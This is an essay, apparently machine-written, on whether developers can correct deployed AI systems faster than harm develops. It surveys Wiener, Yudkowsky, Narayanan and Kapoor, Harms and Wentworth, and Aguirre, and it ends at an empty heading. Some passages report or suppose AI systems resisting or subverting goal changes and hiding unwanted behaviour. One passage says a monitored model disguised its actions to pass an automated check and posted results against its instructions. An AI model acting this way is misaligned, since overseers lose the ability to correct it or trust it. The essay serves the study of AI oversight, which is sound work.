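# Correction lag and action speed: can developers revise an AI system's objectives faster than its harm develops?

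## What it means to correct an AI system after release

Developers can change an AI system after release by editing its instructions, training it further, or replacing it with a newer model. The system keeps running between these changes, and many systems now work as agents, which take a series of actions with tools such as a web browser or a payment account, with little or no human approval of each step. Correction lag is the time from when a system starts behaving harmfully to when a fix takes effect everywhere the system runs. People who study AI risk disagree about whether this lag is short enough for revisions to keep AI systems behaving as intended.

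### The flawed goal and the moving goal

The disagreement grew out of an older argument about optimisers, systems that search among possible actions for the one that scores highest by some measure. A standard example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and appears in *Edge instantiation*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital. Bill Hibbard had suggested giving AI systems the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that the highest-scoring outcome would be a universe filled with molecule-sized smiling faces, because more faces fit if they are smaller. The entry credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the features that the goal leaves out to extreme values.

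Penalising a bad outcome may not help much, because the system can switch to the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an imagined AI system with the goal of human happiness. The system starts planning to give people heroin, and its programmers notice in time and add a penalty for that. It then plans to give people cocaine. When the programmers penalise every drug on the official list, it starts developing a drug that is not on the list. Later it plans to pay people to administer heroin, and then to advertise heroin. By the last round, the system has become too capable for anyone to edit it against its will.

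The argument holds only if the system chooses actions by their consequences or by some similar search, the range of possible actions is too rich for anyone to list, and the programmers lack a complete definition of what they value. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments under the entry that reasonable people would mostly not build such a system, since maximising a goal minus a list of exceptions looks doomed from the start.

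Another reply is that the goal does not stay fixed, which leaves the point about extremes unchallenged. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, writes that developers of large language models usually correct the major problems in training before release, then find and patch the rarer ones afterwards. Hudson judges this largely successful so far, provided that models accept the changes or cannot resist them. A patch may be needed because developers specified the goal badly, as when training for users' approval produced models that flattered them, because the system learned a well-specified goal wrongly, or because people changed their minds about what they want.

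Much alignment theory is in tension with that practice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a large body of safety work that refines or constrains objectives but still treats them as fixed once specified. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) argues that a specification becomes a trap when it stops updating from the process it governs. This partly supports the reply. Spizzirri wants systems whose values stay open to revision throughout, but does not settle whether anyone can build them.

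The old argument also includes a condition about timing. Arbital concedes that the happiness story might end safely if, among other things, the system did nothing disastrous before the programmers edited its goal. Defenders of revision think this condition will usually hold, but their critics think it will fail in the most important cases.

### The correction loop

Here, an AI system's objective means what its training, instructions and settings lead it to pursue, whether or not anyone has written it down as a formula. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers draw up detailed specifications of how a model should behave, which guide the technical teams and the people who label training data. If a system departs from its specification, its objective is the one it actually pursues. A proxy objective covers only part of what the people behind the system want.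 For example, closing claims quickly is only part of what an insurer wants from its claims department. Repairing one proxy often means adding another, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) warns that the added defences may game their own objectives or be gamed by the models they oversee.

Control here has its engineering meaning of repeatedly measuring a result and adjusting in response. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, divide this feedback loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. Delay can build up in several places when the system is a released AI, so a finer division is useful. The correction loop is the cycle of noticing a fault, diagnosing it, deciding on a change, and then building, testing and deploying that change.

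It can take a very long time to notice that something is causing harm. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and the essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* points out that nobody could have found its harm by testing the fuel in a laboratory, because the harm showed only after decades of large-scale use. The essay also imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard, and the messages stop even though the errors continue. Spizzirri describes a harder case, in which the measure itself goes out of date. Developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it should explain itself clearly, but it later produces clear, convincing explanations that do not match its internal processing. A test of clarity would not detect this, and according to Spizzirri, more training data of the old kind would not help.

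Developers then have to trace the fault to the prompt, the training, a tool, or the way people use the system. Someone with authority has to decide that a change is worth making. Engineers make the change, and testers check that it works and that the system has not replaced the faulty behaviour with a similar one. Finally, the change has to reach every running copy, including those that customers operate themselves.

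The system might also delay its own correction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, a web supplement to their book on AI risk, accept that developers want to improve an AI's goals step by step. They expect most smart systems to subvert each step, since a system is less likely to achieve its present goal if that goal is changed. Hudson mentions that a system could hide unwanted behaviour, which would delay its discovery, or prevent people from sending updates, which would block the last stage of correction. If the obstruction succeeded completely, the system would never be corrected. Critics in the online discussion *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals* reply that this argument explains why a system with a fixed goal would protect it, but not why such a system would emerge.

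Developers have faster and slower routes for a change:

- A prompt is text that the system reads before it starts a task, so new wording can take effect almost at once.
- A fine-tune is a further round of training on chosen examples, which takes longer and alters the model itself.
- A new model replaces the old one and is usually the slowest route.

Rollback, returning a deployed system to an earlier version, is also quick, but it only helps if the earlier version lacked the fault. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a design for agents that learn from human corrections. Stored corrections change the system's outputs within hours without changing the model, and slower fine-tuning follows once enough corrections have accumulated. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) recommends keeping versions of policies, thresholds and test suites and updating them whenever new failures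 appear, because deployment can cause proxy objectives to drift.

The revision interval, which is the time between one change of objective and the next, can be short even when the correction lag is long. Suppose an insurer runs an agent that handles claims, and edits its prompt every Monday. One week the agent starts closing some claims by asking for documents that the customers have already sent. Its figures improve because it is closing claims faster, and nobody notices the fault until the complaints report arrives 60 days later. Staff then need six days to diagnose the fault and to agree on, write and test a new instruction, which they release the following Monday. The revision interval is seven days throughout, but the correction lag is between 66 and 73 days. Staff make at least eight edits in the meantime, none of them aimed at the fault. Editing the prompt every day would shorten the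 lag by a week at most. Producing the complaints report every 30 days could shorten it by a month.

### Four shapes of harm

The damage a system does during a given correction lag depends on its action speed, which is how much it changes in the world per unit of clock time. Before the same fix arrives, an agent that handles a thousand claims an hour can do a hundred times the damage of one that handles ten. The damage depends just as much on how the harm develops.

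Some harm reaches its full size at once and does not spread, as when an agent garbles a report or overwrites a file that has a backup. Whether the developer changes the agent in an hour or in a month makes no difference to that harm, because the change only prevents later cases.

If cases arrive at a steady rate, the total harm is the daily harm multiplied by the lag in days. An agent that wrongly refuses ten claims a day will wrongly refuse 700 over a 70-day lag, and half as many if the lag is halved.

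Compounding harm grows in proportion to its present size. Chin and colleagues give the example of a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where each pass through the amplifier makes the next one louder. If nobody intervenes, the doubling time of such a harm is 0.693/*p*, where *p* is its growth rate. A harm that grows at a rate of 0.0693 a day therefore doubles every ten days. Over a correction lag of 70 days, it doubles seven times and grows to 128 times its original size, compared with about 11 times over a lag of 35 days. If the agent works faster and the doubling time drops to five days, a 70-day lag multiplies the harm by more than 16,000.

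Compounding does not always cause lasting damage, though. Chin and colleagues also mention two booksellers on Amazon whose automatic pricing systems reacted to each other until a book was priced at more than $23 million. Nobody was going to buy it at that price, and a person could fix the error by typing in a new one.

Irreversible harm is harm that no later correction can undo, and a single act can cause it. In 2018 an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Chin and colleagues report that its driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or to predict her path. A later software change could protect other people, but developers could not have noticed the fault, built a fix and tested it in the seconds available to save her. The useful measures against this kind of harm come before the act,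 such as a human approval step or a limit on what the system may do.

The size of a harm and its reversibility are separate matters. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even a civilisation-scale disaster may be recoverable if people survive with the capacity to rebuild and to direct their own affairs. They also describe a permanent loss of human influence that could happen gradually, without any single disaster, as institutions delegate more and more. Correction would then have to come before the loss became permanent, and people might not know when that point was.

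### The claim about feedback

A recurring claim in the dispute is that correction stabilises a system only if the feedback loop runs faster than the harm develops. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year, which is unlikely to keep a room comfortable however good the heater is. They also describe a security guard who passes a certain door every three minutes. An intruder, who can act at any moment, has two and a half clear minutes between checks.

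Taken literally, the claim is too broad. A slow correction loop is good enough for bounded harm, and late correction doesn't make a steady harm grow faster. Even a fast loop may not help with a single irreversible act. The claim is strongest for compounding harm, where engineers can state it precisely using the delay margin, the longest delay at which a feedback loop can still stabilise a given process.

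The feedback claim also differs from a more familiar comparison between the growth of AI capability and the growth of human control. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between the two, which widens whenever capability grows faster. They add that control may still be adequate as the gap widens, since the safeguards may have margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. The feedback claim compares the lag in correcting a particular fault with the time that fault takes to do its damage, so a developer could correct one fault in time and another too late in the same week.

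Some hold that regular revision works because developers replace a flawed objective before an AI system has pursued it to an extreme. Others hold that machines act faster than people can correct them, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, so the correction comes after the damage. A third position is that neither view holds in general, and that the outcome depends on the correction lag relative to how fast the particular harm develops.

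## The view that regular revision keeps AI systems on course

The confident side of this dispute also dates to 1960, when Arthur Samuel answered Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal *Science*. Samuel was an IBM computer scientist who had written a program that learned to play checkers. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted on the website Today in Science History. Samuel argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what people have put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or are derived from them by rules the programmer also wrote.

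If Samuel is right, a machine cannot want to keep a goal that its makers want to change. His reply is much weaker against the argument about extremes. The plan to fill the universe with tiny smiling faces would be a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, since it follows from a goal somebody wrote, though nobody wrote the plan itself. He also assumed that a machine can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. That fits a 1960 program better than a language model, which developers train on examples and whose behaviour they partly discover by testing. In the quoted passage, he explains where a machine's intentions come from but doesn't address whether a programmer would notice a bad one in time.

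Samuel kept to his view. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he still referred to Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

Present-day defenders rely less on what machines are and more on how companies release and use them. Their case can be pieced together from the policy statements of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the essays of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton:

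1. No deployed system keeps one objective for long, because its developer keeps editing, retraining and replacing it. The flawed-goal argument needs an objective that stays put while the system pushes it to an extreme.
2. Faults appear first in small and recoverable forms. The flawed-goal argument needs a system that does something disastrous before its programmers have had a useful warning.
3. Each release draws on the faults of the last, so objectives improve. In the story of the AI system and the heroin, each patch only leads to another bad plan.
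4. Organisations are slow to give AI weighty roles, so institutions have time to respond. A system needs a good deal of power to push anything to an extreme.
5. Developers can stop or replace a system that misbehaves. The heroin story ends with a system too capable for anyone to edit against its will.

All five steps are compatible with a proxy going badly wrong when pursued to the extreme. The argument is that no system gets the chance to go that far, so it depends on timing from the first step. Replacing an objective every month helps only if the system needs more than a month to do serious damage and the replacement removes the fault.

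### Learning from each release

OpenAI follows a policy it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a series of systems and uses what happens to each one to make the next one safer. *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this policy on the expectation that AI will develop through a series of increasingly useful systems, and concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to "learn from the current system". OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the work people do, to arrive in a single jump. On that view, developers could learn little from weaker systems and should treat them with more caution than their abilities seemed to call for, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2.

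Whether regular revision works depends on how much more capable each system is than the last. If the increase is small, the new system's faults will probably resemble faults that developers already know. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive for later ones. Regular revision also depends on how soon developers notice a fault, since several generations of models may carry it before anyone does.

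One case gives the policy some support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use the model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not caught. Earlier models had given up when they met the limits of their working environment, but this one often looked for a way round them. Once, it disguised what it was doing to get past an automated check.

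OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion.

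In this case, the faults appeared in a small form and the developer learned from them. They stayed small partly because few people had the model and someone was watching it. Even so, OpenAI could not undo everything the model did. Against its instructions, the model had posted a research result on the public site of a programming contest. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it, and several later record entries credit it. This did no obvious damage, but if the model had posted someone's medical records, closing the page quickly would also have been too late. OpenAI warns that as models take on longer tasks, the failures that tests miss may have greater consequences.

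### Slow adoption

The argument about adoption comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They distinguish inventing an AI method from building products with it, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Electricity, for example, had still not shown up in the productivity statistics nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

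Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved in a loop, as better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round. In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expects the large changes to take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, conclude that people need not worry so much about how fast AI capabilities develop, because risks arise when somebody deploys a system and institutions can step in at many points along the way.

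Supporters of this view apply it to flawed goals. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the request literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. They argue that such a system would never get control of anything important, because it would already have failed in lesser jobs.

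Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the point about machine speed, arguing that most work does not require very fast reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and people keep control of the whole. This is a good answer for tasks that need speed, but an agent can also do other tasks very quickly or many at once, such as handling a thousand insurance claims an hour.

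The sharpest criticism of the adoption argument comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply by a forecasting group that expects much faster progress. The group argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals, where software for predicting sepsis spread slowly and performed badly. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly answered figures of this kind by noting that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both sets of figures are now old, and hours of use may be a poor measure of risk, since a doctor can act on a single bad answer.

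The same reply cites an incident in 2025, when the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting violent abuse after an untested update. Its operator took it down after some hours and soon put it back, and millions of people kept using it for factual questions. A defender of revision can fairly say that the operator caught the fault within a day. But a revision had caused the fault, and because the chatbot was already in public use, it had no chance to fail first in a job where mistakes mattered less.

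Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They accept that regulators could be too late if adoption were fast enough, although in April 2025 they had seen no such case in high-stakes tasks. They also acknowledge that regulators have been slow to act on the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, and that market pressure has arguably not been enough. Investigators can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash, but researchers still disagree about what these algorithms do to people. If nobody can trace a harm to an algorithm, companies can revise it often without correcting that harm.

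In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that their argument from slow adoption concerns the labour market. An attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, so against misuse Kapoor and Narayanan rely on defenders having good tools and on society's capacity to absorb and repair damage. Slow adoption gives people more time before they hand a task to an agent, but it does not slow the agent down once it is at work.

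Narayanan's position on self-improving AI has also shifted. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that their framework would still hold if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives self-improvement as an example of how one might arise. The AI Futures Project instead expects progress to be continuous but extremely fast, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep. If this is right, OpenAI could be correct that AI arrives as a series of systems and still have too little time to learn from each one.

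### Stopping a system

Developers do sometimes stop, and OpenAI, the company best known for iterative deployment, does not rely on it alone. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one type of training in August, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal security test. In another 2026 statement, OpenAI calls for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, and cites its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who thinks the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution".

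OpenAI could make these pauses quickly because it was still running the models itself. A developer has much less power over a model that thousands of customers have built into their operations, and almost none over copies that people have downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest relying partly on circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and on designs that let people reverse what the system does. A circuit breaker can keep up with a fast agent, but someone has to know beforehand which quantity to monitor.

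### Whether revision can produce a system that accepts revision

All of this assumes the system lets people correct it. Researchers call a system that reliably does so corrigible, and they disagree about whether developers could build one by the same step-by-step method. In October 2025, the alignment researcher Max Harms published *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* in response to John Wentworth, who wrote *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* and is sure the method cannot work. Harms disagrees only with that certainty. He thinks the method probably would not work and that trying it on a superintelligence would be reckless.

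Harms starts from an imagined AI system called Yunna, which can run as thousands of cooperating copies and resembles a team of a thousand very clever, very fast people. Its developers have trained it to accept correction, using carefully prepared examples that contain some mistakes. It behaves well in situations like those in its training but might go badly wrong in others. The developers can read its reasoning, study its internal workings and set traps for it. They also decide how many copies run and how fast. Harms therefore assumes that developers control the system's action speed, which is a large part of what critics of revision doubt.

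Harms then estimates the chance that each danger ruins the project: 25% for a sudden jump in ability, 50% for deception, and 70% for people's confusion about what corrigibility is or how to measure it. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. He presents this as thinking out loud. The figure would be higher if the dangers tended to occur together, and lower if he missed another danger.

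Wentworth objected in the comments that training rewards what a model produces and cannot directly reward the thinking behind it. If people reward a model for searching its own mind for bad intentions, the model may find faking the search easier than doing it. Harms replied by comparing the model to a student of algebra. Passing one test does not prove that the student understands algebra, but harder tests add evidence, and so do tests taken with the teacher out of the room. He conceded that motives are harder to test for than skills, especially when the subject knows people are watching, and suggested testing isolated copies that believe they are unobserved.

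Wentworth was not persuaded. In his experience, people who measure something indirectly are so often wrong about what they are measuring that they would do better to ignore the result. He thinks fields make progress when they have a way to avoid this problem, such as customers who can recognise a bad product. If he is right, revising the system faster would not help, because developers would be correcting it towards the wrong objective.

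Harms also imagines a critic who objects that the system will turn on its developers before they finish. He answers that turning on them is a kind of behaviour, and they have trained the system to behave well in settings like the laboratory where they are working on it. The imperfect training would then have to hold up only until they had improved it. This requires less than permanent safety, but it still sets a deadline, and Harms does not estimate how long the work would take.

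### The first critical try

A more general objection is that small failures may not prepare developers for the first large one. Yudkowsky argues that developers must succeed at alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend, on the first critical try, when the system is powerful enough that people could not recover from a failure. Earlier failures come from systems too weak to do that much damage, so they may be a poor guide. For example, updating a model that is unable to resist gives developers little practice for updating one that can.

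Christiano, who also objected to the heroin story, agrees that people would have to get such an attempt right, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it. For example, researchers can reproduce alignment failures in small models and set standards that current methods do not meet for understanding a model's internal workings. He worries that nothing forces developers to solve these problems before they go on, and that they have no clear way to tell which small failures resemble the large one. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder for science.

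This reply changes what the revision view needs. Developers who learn only from faults in released products have to wait for harm to appear. If they provoke faults in a laboratory, they can learn before anyone outside it is harmed, though only about the faults they have thought to provoke. Developers may also go through a period of deploying many systems that are each somewhat dangerous, rather than face a single critical try. They could then use what they learn from one system to correct another, as long as no failure is beyond repair.

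## The view that machines act faster than people can correct them

In his 1960 warning, Wiener argued against something close to the revision view. Many people already held the view that Samuel would defend in his reply, and they concluded that a machine's makers could change its policy whenever they liked. Wiener granted that people might always eventually understand their machines. But he argued that a machine works so quickly that they might understand it only after it had finished its task, when their criticism could no longer make a difference.

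The argument applies even to machines that are no more intelligent than people. Wiener pointed to checkers programs like Samuel's, which after 10 to 20 hours of play could beat the person who had programmed them. These programs adjusted their strategy based on earlier games and used tactics their opponents had not foreseen. Although losing at checkers does no harm, Wiener thought the programmer no longer had fully effective control.

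People steer by feedback, so they need information as well as the power to act. A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even if the brakes work. Wiener compared this with locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient can't sense their position and so cannot stand up. Similarly, an off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as requiring people who can detect a serious problem and step in "while intervention can still alter the outcome". It mentions that OpenAI engineers saw unauthorised traffic from test agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July.

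Two of Wiener's examples show delays at different stages of correction. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water and cannot stop it. He notices the problem at once, but if he had to search his master's library for the right spell, he might drown before he found it. In the other example, the owner of a bottle factory has programmed it for maximum production and could stop it at any time. But by the time he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier, the unsaleable bottles may have bankrupted him.

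The factory does not need to be especially fast to ruin its owner. Its harm adds up at a steady rate until it exceeds what he can afford. If he can absorb the cost of 90,000 unsold bottles and the factory makes 1,000 a day, he has 90 days to find out that nobody is buying them. A delay of six months would ruin him. He could avoid this by checking his sales more often or by running the factory at less than half speed.

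Wiener thought trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster. His example of a process slower than a person was science, in which 50 years are like a day in someone's life, so an individual scientist sees too little of it to judge where it is going.

Wiener is often remembered for demanding that people be quite sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. In the article, he applies this demand on the condition that people cannot effectively interfere with the machine once they have started it, because it acts too fast and irrevocably for them to get the information they need in time. His argument allows for an imperfect purpose and later corrections where people can interfere in time. Defenders of revision could accept this and still think that few AI systems meet the condition.

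### Why changing the goal often may not be enough

If developers revise a system's goal every month, the system still pursues each version for a month. The argument about extremes requires only that a goal last long enough for the system to do serious damage, and a faster system needs less time.

Suppose an agent works 50 times as fast as a person. In 30 days it would do as much as a person does in 1,500 days, or just over four years. To limit it to a month's worth of human work between revisions, its developers would have to revise its goal about every 14 hours. Each revision would also have to take account of what the agent had just done, or it would be as uninformed as the weekly edits to the insurer's prompt.

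*Human-controllable AI* (2025) similarly argues that if a system changes quickly enough, managers who review it once a day can only find out afterwards what has happened. They can add tools for monitoring and explaining the system, but these may be hard to understand too. When several systems affect one another, controlling one may not be enough to control the result.

Changing a goal also leaves the effects of earlier goals in place. If the owner of the bottle factory set a new production target every month, the bottles he had already made would still be in the warehouse. If every target rewarded output regardless of sales, the warehouse could fill as quickly under twelve monthly targets as under a single target for the year.

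Revising a system's goals does give some protection if successive goals have different flaws, because a system that neglects one thing this month and another next month may not take either kind of neglect to an extreme. But developers who haven't found the fault have little reason to expect their edits to vary the flaws this way. Even if the flaws do vary, one bad enough goal could lead the system to do something irreversible.

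### Where trial and error breaks down

Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) starts from the usual engineering process, in which people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. He argues that if this works for AI, people will probably survive, so those who want to improve the odds should study the cases where it fails. Some of his cases concern speed, but most are about whether developers can see that anything is wrong.

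A sudden jump in ability is a problem of speed because developers would face Yudkowsky's first critical try before they had practised on anything similar. In the discussion of the essay, one reader argued that the real danger is an irreversible catastrophe, and Wentworth agreed. Trial and error may eventually find a solution, but it has to do so before the catastrophe. If each round of finding and fixing faults takes two months and the dangerous system is a year away, developers get six rounds, or none if the jump comes without warning. The reader added that even with gradual progress, the systems keep becoming more capable, so developers are not working on quite the same problem each time.

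Developers can't correct faults they don't notice. A system might behave well in order to deceive them, but Wentworth is at least as worried about faults that nobody is deliberately hiding. He criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. He accepts that this fixes some problems, but argues that it also favours whatever faults the judges tend to overlook, even in a weak model. Training more often could then make matters worse by removing the visible signs of a fault but not the fault itself.

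Developers may also fail to see a danger because they don't know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The generator works and he shares the plans, but he never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. An AI system might suggest such questions, but people would still have to judge its answers. A medieval lord who knew nothing of gunpowder would have no easy way to check a warning that a mixture of dung, coal and brimstone would explode.

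Sometimes people cannot easily measure what they want. In an example Wentworth takes from Christiano, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try several methods and see which works best. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice cannot test methods this way, because Bob's vote doesn't show whether the help was good. Wentworth thinks working out what people want is a central part of aligning AI, so developers cannot rely on trial and error to do it.

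With leaded petrol, both the speed of the harm and people's ability to see it mattered. The harm developed too slowly for people to follow, so it is closer to Wiener's example of science than to his bottle factory. Wentworth worries about a future harm that, like lead, gradually makes people less intelligent or more aggressive. Such a harm could also make them worse at noticing and correcting it.

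Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between failing to understand a system and building systems faster than anyone can check them. They regard the second as a choice, because checking takes time and competition discourages developers from taking it. They want AI laboratories to publish how long they spend building a system and checking it, which would at least show whether the gap between the two is growing.

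Another reader objected that Wentworth's essay wrongly treats trial and error as something that either works or fails. The reader pointed out that training on human feedback fixes some problems while hiding others, and argued that the difficulty of alignment might lie anywhere on a scale, so a somewhat better method could make the difference between success and failure. Wentworth replied that such intermediate cases are rare, because companies and engineers will fix the easily visible problems anyway. He accepted that if he became convinced trial and error could work, he would ask how useful it was rather than only whether it worked.

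The objection that machines act faster than people can correct them is strongest when developers can detect a fault but may not fix it in time. Halving the correction lag may prevent one disaster but not another, so calling correction a success or a failure makes little sense without saying how fast it is. But if nobody ever notices the fault, it doesn't matter how quickly developers could have released a fix.

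### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that people could not keep meaningful control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than they are. He defines control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks the system's speed and complexity would make control impossible or meaningless even if its goals matched people's perfectly. He compares the people overseeing it to a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the rate of a rapidly growing company.

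While this executive sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass at the company. If the staff work without stopping, as AI agents can, they do ten 40-hour weeks of work before the executive wakes. If they take evenings and weekends off, the same 400 hours are a little under two and a half calendar weeks for them. An hour's meeting with the executive takes 50 hours of company time.

The executive would also have far too much to read. If the staff produced one ten-page report every eight hours, 500 pages would arrive during her eight-hour working day. She would have to rely on the staff's own summaries.

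In *Import AI 435*, his newsletter on AI research, Clark describes how the staff mean well but can't keep waiting for such a slow executive, so they find ways around her and gradually take over her decisions. The analogy is persuasive because nobody has to be hostile or dishonest. The executive could still announce new goals every day, and the staff might even follow them, but the important decisions would no longer reach her.

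Chief executives control organisations that can do far more than they could alone. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, note that executives do this through a hierarchy, but caution that AI may differ from a human organisation in its speed and in how widely it can deceive people. Managers in a human hierarchy also work at the same speed as their staff and can intervene the same day. Aguirre's executive would need managers as fast as her staff, and if those managers were AI systems, she would have to find a way to trust them.

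Speed alone doesn't take control away from people. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* includes the objection that people don't generally lose power by owning software far superior to them, even if it makes many decisions while carrying out their wishes. A calculator is much faster than an accountant, but the accountant decides what to calculate and can check the answer. The analogy works best for systems that have wide discretion and don't wait for approval between steps.

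The company would also have to deal with customers, regulators and experiments that had not sped up. According to *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), compulsory waits for authorisation constrain superintelligent agents most, because these agents are so efficient that they have less wasted time for the waits to absorb. If a tenth of a project's time is waiting for the outside world and the company does everything else 50 times as fast, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/50, or 11.8%, of its original time, which makes it about 8.5 times as fast overall. While the executive slept for eight hours, the company would make about 68 hours of ordinary progress instead of 400.

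Aguirre (2023) suggests in *Keep the Future Human* that superintelligent systems could operate hundreds of times faster than people. If a tenth of a project's time were spent on waiting that they could not shorten, they would finish it less than ten times sooner. But some work done entirely on computers involves little waiting, so this would limit them less. Systems that can get around the people in charge of them might also get around a regulator.

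The analogy takes the company's speed as given, but developers may be able to set an AI system's speed, as Harms assumed. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that competition and the economic benefits of delegation push developers towards giving up control. If so, they may be able to slow a system down and still not do it.

### A controller that is too slow

Barrett and colleagues describe the problem using a safety engineering method that treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits. In their simplest case, the controller is a person or team at the company that runs an AI service. The controller can revise the prompt or the model, add safeguards, or shut the service down.

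Under this method, such an action can be unsafe in four ways. The controller may fail to take it when it is needed, take it when it isn't, take it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time. Barrett and colleagues think the last two could be especially hard to avoid when an AI system is much faster than its controller.

A controller who cannot react in time has to predict what will happen. Someone too slow to catch a falling glass can still move it away from the edge of the table beforehand, because anyone can foresee that it might fall. Barrett and colleagues warn that people may be poor at predicting a complex, fast AI system. If the system is working against them, the outcome may depend on which side can observe, decide and act sooner.

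Frequent revisions can fix known faults but could make later ones harder to predict. Barrett and colleagues include model updates among the changes that can leave a controller with an outdated understanding of a system. A team that gets a new model every month may still be relying on what it learned from the old one.

They illustrate their method with an imagined intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor suspects' chats for bomb threats. Staff check samples of the messages it flags and those it doesn't, and compare its results with threats they hear about from other sources. If the agent performs badly, they might withdraw it too late, or put it back into service before they have fixed it. Adding a new keyword might even make it less accurate overall. The agent doesn't have to be fast for this to be dangerous, because a single missed threat could lead to an explosion.

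Barrett and colleagues treat slow reactions as only one cause of lost control. People may know that they should shut a system down but refuse because their business depends on it. They may also relax their precautions after a period without accidents, even if they were just lucky. The analysis excludes self-improving systems and groups of interacting agents, and Barrett and colleagues consider it an open question whether their framework applies to superintelligence. They identify ways people could lose control but do not estimate how likely each one is.

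### Less time for trial and error

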